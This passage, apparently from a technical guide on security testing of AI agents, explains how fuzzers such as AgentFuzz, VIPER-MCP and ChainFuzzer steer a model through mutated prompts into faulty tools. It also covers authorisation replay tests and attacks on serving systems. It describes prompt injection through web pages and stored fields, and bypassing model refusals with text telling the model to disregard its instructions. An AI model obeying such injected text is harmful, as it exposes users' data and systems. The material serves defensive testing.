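Suppose the refund tool's schema requires an order number (a whole number), an amount (a number of at least 0.01) and a reason (text). In the test database, order 4417 belongs to Anna, who paid €38 for it, and order 4418 belongs to Boris. Logged in as Anna, the test program starts from a valid request to refund €38 on order 4417 and changes one thing at a time.

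| Change | Value sent | Correct result | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Amount is the text "thirty-eight" | Rejection that names the field | Internal error, or a refund of zero recorded as paid |
| Boundary value | Amount is 38.01 | Rejection | The shop refunds more than Anna paid |
| Missing field | No amount | Rejection | The tool silently refunds the full price |
| Another customer's order | Order number is 4418 | Refusal | The shop refunds Boris's order at Anna's request |

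A fuzzer can generate the first and third tests from the schema alone, and the schema also determines the correct results. The boundary test is harder to generate because the schema gives only a lower limit. The fuzzer will try 0 and 0.01, but the schema doesn't identify 38.01 as a value to test, since the upper limit is the price of this particular order. A fuzzer that follows dependencies could take the price from the order lookup and add a cent, but only if someone has specified that the two numbers are related.

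The last request tests for broken authorisation. It satisfies the schema because an OpenAPI specification cannot express which users may access which orders. Sahin and colleagues note that OWASP ranked this fault, called broken object level authorisation, first in its 2023 list of API security risks.

### Replaying one request under each role

To test authorisation, the tester records one request that works and sends it again under other identities. For example, Anna's refund request for order 4417 should succeed when sent by Anna, a support agent or an administrator. If Boris sends it, it should fail with code 403, which means he is logged in but lacks permission. Without a session token, it should fail with code 401, which means the service cannot identify the requester. The test program repeats this for every tool.

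The program should first send the requests that ought to be refused, or restore the database before each replay. Otherwise, Boris's request might be refused only because Anna's refund had already been made. It should also check the database after each refusal, in case the tool returned an error but made the refund anyway.

The user's identity must come from the session token, never from the tool's arguments. If the refund tool accepted a customer number as an argument, the model would fill it in, and anyone who could influence the model could claim to be somebody else. A direct test also has to go through the layer that attaches the identity. If the test program calls the underlying function with an administrator's database account, every replay will succeed, whether or not the application checks anything.

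Sahin and colleagues tried to automate these tests without a written access policy, assuming only that the tester can supply logins for at least two users. Their fuzzer infers the rules from the 401 and 403 responses it receives, then looks for inconsistencies. Reporting every case in which one user reaches another's data would produce many false alarms, since administrators and moderators are often entitled to it. If a user may not delete a record but may overwrite it, the check on overwriting is probably missing. If a service rejects a request with bad credentials but accepts the same request with none, it probably checks credentials only when a request includes them.

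Another of their rules applies to the support assistant. If looking up order 4418 returns "forbidden" but looking up a non-existent order returns "not found", Anna can work out which order numbers are real. The assistant could reveal the same information in conversation by wording the two refusals differently.

Their fuzzer found every fault they had planted in nine small APIs, and more than 300 distinct faults in 36 existing ones. None of the faults in the existing APIs was SQL injection or a missing authorisation check of the delete-or-overwrite kind. The rule for missing checks also found nothing in eight deliberately vulnerable APIs, possibly in part because the fuzzer changed the passwords of its own test accounts and locked itself out. In an earlier experiment that left out the password endpoints, the rule did find a missing check in one of the eight. There is therefore little evidence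 that the most important rule works. The shop can avoid the guesswork by putting its policy for four tools and three roles in a twelve-cell table and having the test program compare each response with it.

### MCP servers

The shop's email tool might come from an MCP server that another company wrote. MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions in another program. Each request carries a version number, an id, a method name and parameters. A session opens with a handshake (`initialize`), after which the client can list the tools and their schemas (`tools/list`) and run a tool (`tools/call`). A fuzzer can follow the same steps, so it needs no separate specification.

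From there, the fuzzer can change the values inside a well-formed message, as with the refund tool. This is argument fuzzing, and it matters because, as *VIPER-MCP* (2026) explains, MCP servers often have direct access to files and processes and rely on the agent to construct safe arguments. The fuzzer can also change the message itself, which is protocol fuzzing. It might send a wrong version number, leave out the id, name a method that does not exist or request a tool before the handshake.

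MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source tool, sends a server realistic data and then hostile data. It can confine the server's file operations so that a successful attack does not damage the tester's machine. Its published results should be read with caution because the tool counts every exception as a vulnerability, including correct rejections. Its *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* lists 49 of 50 runs against a chart-drawing server as vulnerabilities, but also praises that server for rejecting malformed input properly. Some runs exceeded 60 seconds or failed while drawing the chart. Those may be real faults, but a developer would have to pick them out of the list.

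*CVE-2025-53366* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a fault in the MCP Python SDK, a library developers use to build their own servers. In versions before 1.9.4, a malformed request could cause an unhandled validation error, after which the server returned 500 errors until somebody restarted it. The attacker needed no account and no help from a user. The entry rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10, although the fault affected only availability. Careful code in the email tool would not have helped, because the fault was in the library.

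A tester can easily misread such a failure. If the fuzzer sends 1,000 malformed messages and the third one disables the server, the remaining 997 also return errors, and the log appears to show 998 bad inputs. Sending a known good request after each malformed one avoids this. If the good request fails, the preceding message is the most likely cause, and the fuzzer should restart the server before it continues.

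Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, applied these methods to 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. His tool completed the handshake, listed each server's tools, called them with attack strings and sent malformed messages. The protocol fuzzing produced findings on 52 servers, meaning that they answered with internal details, such as file paths, instead of a standard error. The tool also flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and possible server-side request forgery on 29. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice, possibly inside a private network. In one confirmed case, a request for such an address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary one.

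Flags outside the authentication category add up to 275, but Padilla counts only 68 reportable vulnerabilities in all. He set the thresholds for his confidence scores by trial and reviewed the results alone. His best-known figure is that 91.8 per cent of the servers lacked OAuth (a standard way of granting access), but some of these used other keys, so not all were open. He left out denial-of-service tests because the servers belonged to other people, but a team testing its own server before release can include them.

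One of his tests suits the shop because the shop uses somebody else's server. The program requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports any name or schema that has changed without the notification the protocol provides for. The shop could also save the list, including descriptions, at release and compare it with the current one every day.

### Fuzzing the system that runs the model

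The model-serving API also runs on conventional software. A serving system such as vLLM or SGLang handles many requests at once and keeps intermediate results in a store called the KV cache to avoid processing the same text twice. One request can therefore affect others. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a grey-box fuzzer built to look for such effects.

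GRIEF's test input is a timed schedule of individually valid requests from several clients, including cancellations and disconnections. GRIEF mutates a schedule by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two schedules. It uses response times, memory use and records of cache activity to select which schedules to develop further.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of the two systems, with a very small model to keep the runs fast. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, though their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Of those 13, seven corrupted data or broke the separation between requests, four slowed other users down, and two caused crashes or hangs. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers.

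The corruption faults would be the hardest for an operator to notice. In one test, a larger model had to add up a family's baby clothes. It gave the correct answer, 87, in all ten runs when the request ran alone, and 63 in all ten when a certain other request ran beside it. The wrong answer was fluent and the server reported no error. In another test, one client repeated a single valid request for 47 minutes. Before the attack, other users' requests waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for their first piece of output. During it, only 16 of their requests received any output, and the median wait was 18.8 seconds. GRIEF took about two minutes to find the crash in SGLang, which needed a schedule of 53 events.

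Detecting a wrong answer is difficult because a model's output can vary without any fault. GRIEF first flags delays, stalls and odd outputs, and then replays the schedule with settings that remove deliberate randomness. If the new output *y′* differs from the original *y*, GRIEF goes to the first position *p* where they part and computes

Δ = *L*ₚ(*y′*ₚ) − *L*ₚ(*y*ₚ),

where *L*ₚ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token during the replay. If the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF treats the difference as a near-tie and dismisses it. Suppose the replay gives "87" a value of −0.1 and "63" a value of −6.0. Then Δ is 5.9, which makes "87" about 365 times as likely, and chance is a poor explanation for the original "63". As a further check, GRIEF can look in the cache records for data that one request should not have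 taken from another.

The shop can run such tests on a serving system it operates itself. If another company hosts the model, the shop would need that company's permission, since a successful test might disrupt other customers. Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they controlled. They caution that severity in a real deployment depends on rate limits, monitoring and how the operator separates customers.

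### What a direct call proves

Direct calls are fast: RESTler averaged more than four tests a second on the blog service, and Sahin and colleagues write that a fuzzer can make hundreds of thousands of calls in an hour. When the target is a tool and not the serving system, there are also no model calls to pay for, whereas the previous section's plan for 1,200 sessions needed 24,000. Failures are easier to reproduce too, because no model chooses different arguments the second time. Atlidakis and colleagues could easily reproduce most of the bugs they found in GitLab, except for some that needed two requests at almost the same moment. The fuzzer of Sahin and colleagues saves each fault as a test that developers can rerun after a repair, and Padilla's produces machine-readable reports.

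However, a direct call can show that a tool is faulty, but not that an attacker can make the model send that call. Anyone can call an MCP server that is open to the internet, so an attacker can make the same call as the test without going through the model. Customers can reach the refund tool only through the assistant. If a customer types order number 4418, the model may well copy it into the refund request. The model is much less likely to produce an amount written as a list of nested objects, and the application may reject it before the tool runs.

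*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) includes a disclosed case in which an MCP server for controlling an iPhone simulator passed its arguments to a command shell without sanitizing them. Direct fuzzing could expose the unsafe shell command, but the disclosed attack also needed a prompt injection that made the model write the hostile argument. A team should fix such a tool even if nobody has found an injection that works, because a new model or a changed system prompt could make the attack possible without any change to the tool.

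Calling tools directly also doesn't reveal when the assistant makes a call it shouldn't. If the planted kettle review leads the assistant to email Anna's orders to a stranger, the email tool is working correctly when it sends a valid message to a valid address.

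## How does a fuzzer reach faulty tool code through the model?

Suppose the support assistant's order lookup runs any SQL that someone hides in the order number. To exploit this, a customer has to write a chat message that makes the model choose the lookup and copy the SQL into its argument. Most messages would lead the model to choose another tool or give the lookup an ordinary number. Instead of trying thousands of them, a tester with the source code can start at the line that runs the SQL and work back to a message that reaches it.

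This approach is called directed grey-box fuzzing. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to particular places in the program, rather than inputs that reach any new code. That suits taint-style vulnerabilities, because an input can trigger them only at a sink. Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz at USENIX Security 2025 and describe it as the first directed grey-box fuzzer for agents.

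The running example is the `eval` fault described in the first section. The agent had three tools: a web search, a document search, and a document search with a permission check. Only the tool with the permission check was faulty, and the keyword that led to `eval` was `source_doc`.

### From the dangerous line to a message

AgentFuzz starts from a list of sinks that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. These are functions that run shell commands, run text as Python code, fetch web addresses, fill in page templates or query databases. CodeQL, a tool for searching source code, then finds every place where the agent's code calls one of them. AgentFuzz works on these sink call sites one at a time.

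AgentFuzz builds a call chain by working backwards from the call site. It finds the function that contains the call, then the functions that call that one, and continues until it finds no more callers. In the example, the chain has only two functions, `eval` and the `similarity_search` method of the `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck` class.

The trail ends there because no line of code calls the permission-check tool by name. The agent takes a tool's name from the model's JSON, looks it up in a list and runs whatever it finds. Indirect calls like this are common in Python, and they prevent an analysis of the code alone from connecting the chat endpoint to the sink. At run time the model's output determines which tool runs, so AgentFuzz needs a message that leads the model to name the right one.

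AgentFuzz bases its first messages on the names in the call chain, since developers usually name a tool after what it does. It gives a language model the chain and one worked example about a calculator, then asks it to infer what the tool is for, write a request a user might make of it, and check that the request fits. For instance, the model might write a request to use Elasticsearch, a search engine, with a permission check to find documents containing "Agent". AgentFuzz creates one such seed message for each call chain.

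The method depends on informative names. A class called `Handler2` would give the model little to work with.

### Choosing which message to improve

AgentFuzz sends each seed to the agent, records the execution trace and calculates a score:

F = αS + βD − P

*S* is a semantic score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigns by comparing the function names in the trace with those in the call chain. A run that used the ordinary document search might get 8, because that tool is close in purpose to the target, while a run that used the web search would get much less.

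*D* measures distance in the code:

D = x^(−k)

Here *x* is the length of the shortest path through the program from any function in the trace to the sink. If the analysis finds no path, AgentFuzz treats *x* as infinite and *D* is zero.

*P* is a penalty that stops the fuzzer from working on the same seed forever:

P = γ·(seed selections) + η·(chain selections)

The first count is how often AgentFuzz has selected this seed, and the second is how often it has selected any seed with the same call chain. Liu and colleagues used α = β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and k = 1. They chose these values by running AgentFuzz on some of the applications they later used to evaluate it, which may slightly inflate the results.

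For example, two seeds might share a call chain that AgentFuzz has already selected three times. One of those selections was the first seed, which has a semantic score of 9 and came within two steps of the sink. AgentFuzz has never selected the second seed, which has a semantic score of 3 and came within one step.

First seed: F = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1/2 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 4.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 4.25

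Second seed: F = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 − (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3) = 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.7

AgentFuzz selects the first seed, although the second came closer to the sink, because the semantic score can add up to 5 points, whereas distance can add at most 0.5 when a run stops one step or more before the sink. A one-point difference on the model's ten-point scale therefore counts at least as much as any difference in distance between such runs.

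The penalty corrects this slowly. Each time AgentFuzz selects the first seed again, that seed loses 0.3 points and the second loses 0.1, so the gap of 2.55 shrinks by 0.2. AgentFuzz would choose the second seed after selecting the first 13 more times, unless a better seed joined the pool.

This weighting makes sense because the distance score is zero for every seed until the model picks a tool that the analysis can connect to the sink. Until then, only the semantic score can separate a near miss from a complete failure. The drawback is that the search relies heavily on how one model interprets function names.

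### Two ways to change a message

A message can fail to reach the faulty code because the model chooses the wrong tool, or because the argument does not satisfy the conditions inside the right tool. AgentFuzz has a separate mutator for each problem.

The functionality mutator changes which tool the model chooses. Suppose a seed asks only for documents containing "Agent", and the model uses the ordinary document search. AgentFuzz gives a language model the trace, the target call chain, the score and all earlier attempts with this seed, and has it rewrite the request, for example by adding that the search should include a permission check.

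The right tool now runs, but its argument is "Agent", which lacks the keyword, so the tool never reaches `eval`. The argument mutator compares the trace with the expected path and finds the condition that stopped the run. It then runs the tool's code with real values while recording how each variable depends on the tool's argument, a technique called concolic execution. This shows that the argument must contain `source_doc` and that the text after the colon must equal a value AgentFuzz chooses. Z3, a constraint solver, then finds an argument that meets both requirements.

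AgentFuzz still has to get this argument into the message. It finds the longest text shared by the message and the tool's current argument, here "Agent", and replaces it in the message with the new value. This works only if the model copies that part of the message into the argument unchanged.

In each round, a language model chooses between the two mutators. It receives the reached condition nearest to the sink, the values of the variables in that condition, and the score. If the trace shares nothing with the known path to the sink, AgentFuzz favours the functionality mutator, because refining an argument doesn't help when the agent under test hasn't called the tool.

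Once a run reaches the sink, AgentFuzz stops mutating and inserts a harmless test value. For `eval`, this is a command that prints the number 1, and for a function that fetches web addresses, it is the machine's own address. The oracle is monitoring code that Liu and colleagues attach to the sinks before the campaign. It records what each sink receives and checks whether the test value arrived in a form the sink would act on. The oracle does not use the agent's reply, so a false report of success or failure there does not affect the result.

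### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, with GPT-4o as the model in both the fuzzer and the agents. They allowed five minutes for each of the 828 sink call sites. AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and a manual review confirmed all of them. Thirteen let an attacker run Python code, five let an attacker run shell commands, and two let an attacker insert code into a page template. Ten were server-side request forgery, and four were SQL injection.

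The campaign took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per vulnerability. The time limit largely determined that total, since 828 five-minute limits add up to almost exactly 69 hours. Tokens cost at most $6.90 per application at January 2025 prices. A developer could afford to repeat such a campaign before every release, and Liu and colleagues have published the code and the list of applications and versions they tested.

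They also switched off one part of AgentFuzz at a time. Stock attack strings and ready-made prompts led to only 19 of the 34 vulnerabilities. With the generated seeds but no mutators, AgentFuzz found 25, so the first messages that the model wrote from function names already exposed most of the faults. With the mutators but randomly chosen seeds, it found 26, so mutation added almost nothing until the score directed it to promising seeds. When the score used only distance, AgentFuzz found 27. Each of these numbers is a single count, so differences of one or two could be chance.

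### How many did it miss?

For comparison, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier tool, LLMSmith, to find remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on somebody else's machine. LLMSmith searches source code for a call chain from a function that applications use directly to a dangerous one. It can then try ready-made attack prompts on the chain it finds.

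On the 20 agents, LLMSmith reported 10 true vulnerabilities, all of which AgentFuzz also found, and 332 false ones. Many of the false reports concerned sinks whose input no user could control. Others came from wrongly traced calls, or from code that blocked hostile input in a way LLMSmith did not detect. Liu, Deng and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 13.7 per cent, but that figure comes from 11 frameworks (libraries for building LLM applications) and appears to measure whether LLMSmith traced call chains correctly. A user of a finished application may be unable to exploit a correctly traced chain.

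LLMSmith missed 25 vulnerabilities, 24 of which AgentFuzz found. It missed 16 because its list of sinks contained only three functions, which would be easy to fix. The other nine involved indirect calls, which are harder to handle for any tool that analyzes code without running it.

For AgentFuzz, the paper reports a recall of 97 per cent, where recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that a tool finds:

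recall = 34 / 35 = 97.1 per cent

However, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 20 applications contain. The 35 are the known ones, and AgentFuzz had found 34 of them, so its recall would have been close to 100 per cent even if both tools had missed hundreds of others.

A manual check by Liu and colleagues is more informative. They read the code at a random sample of 83 call sites that AgentFuzz had not flagged. In 78 cases a user could not control what reached the sink, and in four the application's own code blocked anything harmful. The remaining call site was vulnerable to a payload that the agent stores and runs only after a second message. This is presumably the 35th vulnerability in the pool. If one in 83 is typical, the 794 unflagged call sites contain about ten missed vulnerabilities, and the recall is nearer to 77 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single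 hit, and the true number of missed vulnerabilities could plausibly be two or thirty.

An outside test gave a much lower figure for AgentFuzz. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X* (2026), ran three tools on a different set of 35 known faults of this kind. AgentFuzz found seven, LLMSmith found 17, and their own tool found 27. He and colleagues explain that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith often failed to set up and run the application automatically, so the result reflects the difficulty of installing unfamiliar software at least as much as the quality of AgentFuzz's search. The shop's testers would have less trouble because they already have a working copy of their application.

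TaintP2X avoids the installation problem because it doesn't run the applications it scans. It treats the model's output as untrusted, follows it through the source code to the sinks, and uses a language model to discard unlikely results. This let He and colleagues scan 4,772 repositories, which would be impractical if they had to run each one first. They reported 101 paths from model output to a sink, in 75 projects, and developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities by the time of publication. The others may also be real, but someone has to investigate each one because TaintP2X, unlike AgentFuzz, doesn't supply a message that triggers the fault.

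### The same search on MCP servers

*VIPER-MCP* describes a similar fuzzer for MCP servers, such as the one behind the shop's email tool. The previous section covered direct calls, but the attacker in this paper can reach the server only by influencing text that an agent processes. He can type the text into a chat or place it in material that a user asks the agent to handle.

The fuzzer looks for three kinds of fault: command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal. In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file path that leads out of the folder the tool is supposed to use. A tool whose stated purpose is to run any command does not count as faulty for doing so.

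VIPER-MCP analyses the source code in two passes. The first searches for paths along which a tool's argument could reach a sink without an adequate check. It covers 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python, far more than AgentFuzz's list. Each alert gives a file and a line, but the fuzzer must also be told which tool to steer the model towards, and a server may define a dozen tools in one file.

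The second pass lists every function with its first and last line, then finds the smallest function that contains the line in the alert. It also rechecks the path from argument to sink. The result is a call chain that links a particular tool to a particular type of fault. If several tools are candidates, VIPER-MCP creates a chain for each.

Next, a language model writes four messages per chain, all with the same aim but different wording. For example, one presents the request as a routine step in a task, and another as a check that a tool works. VIPER-MCP sends all four to an agent connected to the server and keeps the most successful one.

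From then on, VIPER-MCP corrects the choice of tool and the argument separately. When the model has called the wrong tool, a structure mutator rewrites the text around the argument. When the right tool has run but the argument's value has not reached the sink, a parameter mutator changes only that value. A general instruction to improve the message could solve one problem while undoing progress on the other.

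VIPER-MCP divides its score the same way. A language model gives each seed up to 10 points for reaching the right tool and up to 10 for how far the value travelled towards the sink. VIPER-MCP adds the two and subtracts penalties for repeated selection, as AgentFuzz does. A seed that already calls the right tool can therefore still gain up to 10 points by moving the value further towards the sink.

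To confirm a fault, VIPER-MCP monitors the sinks while the server runs. A separate validator then rates the outcome on a scale from no progress, through hostile input reaching the sink, to a visible effect such as a new file. The large scan described below counted only faults with a visible effect.

### When the model changes the argument

One fault that *VIPER-MCP* reports was in a tool that manages messages about design projects. The tool accepts a web address that should contain a project number. The server puts that part of the address into a file path without checking that it is a number. Someone who supplies a path instead could make the server read a file from another folder.

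In the first round, the best of the four messages was a request to the agent to find out why a project's messages would not load. In the second, the structure mutator made the request more specific, and the model then chose the right tool consistently. In the third, the parameter mutator replaced the project number with a path. The path never reached the server, because the model wrote an ordinary project number into the address before calling the tool.

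The fault was still present, but a tester who had stopped there would have seen only the right tool and a valid argument, because the model had corrected input that looked like a mistake. The record of what the agent sent to the server showed the substitution, so the mutator tried an address that looked more natural as a whole. In the fourth round the model passed that address on unchanged and the monitoring code recorded the path at the file system, and the fifth round produced a visible effect.

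In another case, a command injection, the model kept neutralising special characters in the argument, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds.

Such corrections would also break the step in which AgentFuzz matches a message to a tool's argument, because it assumes that the model copies text unchanged. In the shop, if a tester writes SQL after the number 4417 and the model passes on only 4417, the order lookup will behave normally and appear safe. The tester should record both the message and the argument that the tool received. If they differ, the run has not tested the tool with the original value, and a direct call with that value can show whether the fault exists.

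The correction could also vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat the test before concluding that the model always removes the SQL.

### What VIPER-MCP found

VIPER-MCP, run with GPT-5.4 on 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers, found 106 new vulnerabilities. In a sample of 500 servers, the average run took about 15 minutes. Analyzing the source code took less than a minute and a half of that, and the rest was mainly model calls and running the agent. At that rate, the full collection would take more than 10,000 hours of machine time, or about 97 hours for each vulnerability found.

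Those 106 vulnerabilities don't show how common such faults are. The scan covered only three types of fault and required each server to run in isolation, but some servers depend on outside services that the researchers could not provide.

The paper then compares VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two security experts had judged free of such faults. MCPSafetyScanner uses several cooperating agents to probe a running server without guidance from its code. Cisco's MCP Scanner mainly examines tool descriptions and settings, using a language model as judge.

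| Scanner | Vulnerable servers detected | Miss rate | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 63.8% | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 73.1% | 32 of 130 |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 7.7% | 0 of 130 |

VIPER-MCP's lack of false alarms is credible because it reports a fault only after triggering it. Cisco's scanner was at a disadvantage because a tool's description rarely shows how its code handles an argument. The scanner often flagged tools that were powerful but not faulty. MCPSafetyScanner normally writes a free-text report, so the researchers had to change its instructions to get a plain verdict.

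The miss rate of 7.7 per cent needs more caution. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 67 were in the set because VIPER-MCP had found their faults during its own scan. The other 63 came from public vulnerability databases. According to the paper, the 10 misses occurred because those servers had types of fault that VIPER-MCP does not look for, such as SQL injection. None of its own finds can be of such a type, so all 10 misses should be among the 63 servers from the databases:

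10 / 63 = 15.9 per cent

Even this may be optimistic for servers in general, because the researchers excluded programming languages that VIPER-MCP does not support and got all 63 servers running. It is still far better than the two other scanners' miss rates on the full set. *VIPER-MCP* does not give their results for the 63 servers alone, so an exact comparison is impossible.

The experiments that removed one part at a time used the same 130 servers. Without the second pass over the source code, VIPER-MCP triggered faults on 85 servers instead of 120. With a single general mutator in place of the separate ones, the number was 86. Choosing seeds at random reduced it to 77, which supports AgentFuzz's finding that mutation needs a good score to direct it. The comparison favored the full version, though, because it had already succeeded on 67 of the servers, where a weaker version could only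 match it or do worse.

The choice of model also made a large difference. In another experiment, the researchers tested combinations of five models, with one model writing and judging the attacks and another operating the agent under attack. No combination triggered faults on more than 88 servers, compared with 120 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, the total was 83 to 88 whichever model operated the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, the total never exceeded two because that model refused to produce such messages.

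### Refusals and checks in code

Many agents rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues found that developers often instructed the model to do this even where ordinary code could have blocked the input. The planner in TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, had instructions to reject any request with a potential security risk.

AgentFuzz alone could not show whether these instructions worked, because its harmless test values gave the model no reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the test values with harmful ones and exploited all 34 faults by hand. For 20 of the faults, they did not have to bypass the model's defences. For the other 14, they used simple techniques from the work on LLMSmith, adding text that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

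The extra text was necessary for 14 of the 20 faults that ran code, commands or templates, but for none of the 14 cases of SQL injection and server-side request forgery. This is probably because a command to take over a server looks suspicious, while a request to fetch a web address looks ordinary unless the model knows that the address belongs to a private network.

Models newer than GPT-4o may refuse more often, but the experiment with five models suggests that this would not be enough to prevent attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always refused to write attacks, but when it operated the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the messages, VIPER-MCP still triggered faults on 83 of the 130 servers. A finished message may be harder to recognise as an attack than a request to write one, because it can look like a routine task.

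Checks in code worked much better. In the manual review of 83 call sites, all four that had such checks were secure. One application, for example, allowed only certain numeric values to reach `eval`. Model refusals did not make any call site in the sample secure.

*VIPER-MCP* lists three kinds of check that developers of MCP servers already use. They can pass the parts of a command to the operating system as separate items, so that nothing in an argument can start a new command. They can also accept only values from a fixed list, or work out a file's final path and reject it if it is outside the permitted folder. The first check is the strongest because it removes the opportunity for injection, whereas a list can be incomplete and a path can change after the check. Developers can often avoid the dangerous function entirely. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can use a function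 that only evaluates arithmetic instead of `eval`.

For the order lookup, the equivalent repair is to send the order number to the database separately from the query, so that the database never treats it as SQL. The repair works whether the model passes on the customer's text unchanged, corrects it or refuses the request. It doesn't prevent Anna from looking up order 4418, which is a valid number. To prevent that, the tool also has to check that the order belongs to her.

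## How are faults found that need several tools or stored data?

AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP each steer an agent towards one faulty tool, but some faults appear only when the agent uses several tools in a row. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but if an attacker published the supposed patch, the agent runs the attacker's code.

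Testing the four tools one at a time would miss this fault. The search tool returns links, the download tool fetches a page, and the file tool saves the text it receives, all as intended. A tester might notice that the fourth tool runs any file, but could accept that in an agent meant to run code. The three tools before it determine whether an attacker can choose the file.

### Direct and stored dependence

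In the patch example, the download tool depends directly on the search tool, because its argument is the web address that the search tool returns. The tool that runs code depends indirectly on the file tool, because it opens the patch that the file tool saved earlier. Database records, document indexes, caches and an agent's memory can carry data between tools in the same way as the saved file.

A direct dependence is easy to spot in an execution trace because the same value appears first as a result and then as an argument. An indirect one may be split across separate traces, from sessions days apart and with different users. In the shop, Anna could write an instruction in the reason field of a refund request, and the refund tool would save it with the order. Nothing else would happen in her session. A week later, a support agent might ask the assistant about the order. The order lookup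 would then return Anna's text to the model in a session with access to every customer's orders.

Liu and colleagues found one fault among the call sites AgentFuzz had not flagged, and it depended on stored data. In Devika, an open-source agent, the payload reached the sink only during a second exchange in the same chat. AgentFuzz scores each message by its own trace, so the first message looks like a failed attempt, and nothing in the scoring leads the fuzzer to follow it with a harmless one. Liu and colleagues call this a second-order vulnerability, a type long known in ordinary software, and leave its detection to future research.

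### How ChainFuzzer finds a chain

Trying every combination of tools is impractical. The 20 applications that Wu and colleagues tested average 50 tools each, and 50 tools allow 50⁴, or 6.25 million, sequences of four calls. Their fuzzer, ChainFuzzer, therefore starts from a dangerous operation at the end of a sequence and works backwards to the calls that could lead to it.

It first searches the tools' source code for the same kinds of sink that AgentFuzz targets. It marks a tool as a sink tool only if the tool's inputs can influence what the sink receives, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't qualify.

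ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools directly if one returns a field that matches a parameter of the other, or that contains a matching value. It links them indirectly if one can write to a file or database and the other can later read or run the stored content.

These rules produce many chains that no agent would follow. For example, a tool that summarises a document returns text, and a tool that creates a database index accepts text, but no ordinary task would feed the summary to the index tool. A language model reads each chain and discards those that don't form a plausible task. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that every link was real in 183 of them. They did not measure how many real chains the rules or the model had missed.

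### Repairing the prompt

To make the agent follow the chain, ChainFuzzer next has a language model draft a message that asks for the steps in order. It then runs the message and records the trace. In the patch example, the agent might download the patch and show it to the user without saving it. A second model call compares the trace with the intended chain and identifies what went wrong, in this case that the file never existed. Other common causes of failure are a step that ignores the previous step's result, an argument in the wrong format, a request for the user's approval, and an unplanned call to another tool.

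A third call changes only the part of the message that failed, for example by adding that the agent should save the patch before running it. ChainFuzzer repeats this until the agent completes the chain in five consecutive runs or the budget runs out.

Wu and colleagues tested this trace-guided repair on the 200 sampled chains, running each prompt ten times. The first versions of the prompts completed the chain in 27 per cent of runs, and the repaired versions in 95 per cent. The share of prompts that passed the five-run test rose from 9.5 to 92.5 per cent.

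A repaired prompt proves that the agent can execute the chain, but not that ordinary users would ask for it. This matters little when the attacker is the user, who can write whatever prompt works. When the attacker controls only a web page, an innocent user has to send a request that triggers the same steps, and few users write such detailed requests.

### Placing the test data and checking the effect

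Once the prompt is stable, ChainFuzzer chooses where to insert hostile test data. If the first tool takes content from the user, the data goes into the user's message. If the chain begins with a web search, a download or a stored record, ChainFuzzer puts the data into that outside content or into the tool's result. It tests both places when both are plausible. If the model blocks the data, ChainFuzzer rewrites the data in another form and tries again, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

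ChainFuzzer's oracle depends on the sink. For program code, templates and database queries, it has to observe an effect, such as the output of a test expression. For a web request, the address must belong to an internal or otherwise forbidden target. For shell commands, the test data only has to influence the arguments of a call that runs commands.

### What the 365 faults amount to

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

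| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable prompt | 2,213 |
| Reported vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Of these, needing several tools | 302 |

The faults affected 19 of the 20 applications. The test data entered through the user's message in 225 cases and through outside content in 140. The campaign took 68 hours and used 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, or about 6 million tokens per application. AgentFuzz used 0.69 million tokens per application, although it tested a different set of applications with a different model.

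It is unclear how many separate repairs the 365 faults would require. The paper calls them unique but doesn't define the word, and 365 faults in 199 sink tools is an average of almost two per tool, even if every sink tool is faulty. Suppose a tool that runs shell commands can receive hostile text from a web page, a file or a database record. Those are three chains, but one check inside the tool might fix them all. If ChainFuzzer counted each chain as a separate fault, this would also inflate the 83 per cent share of faults that need several tools, because a sink tool can be called alone in only one way but can end many different chains.

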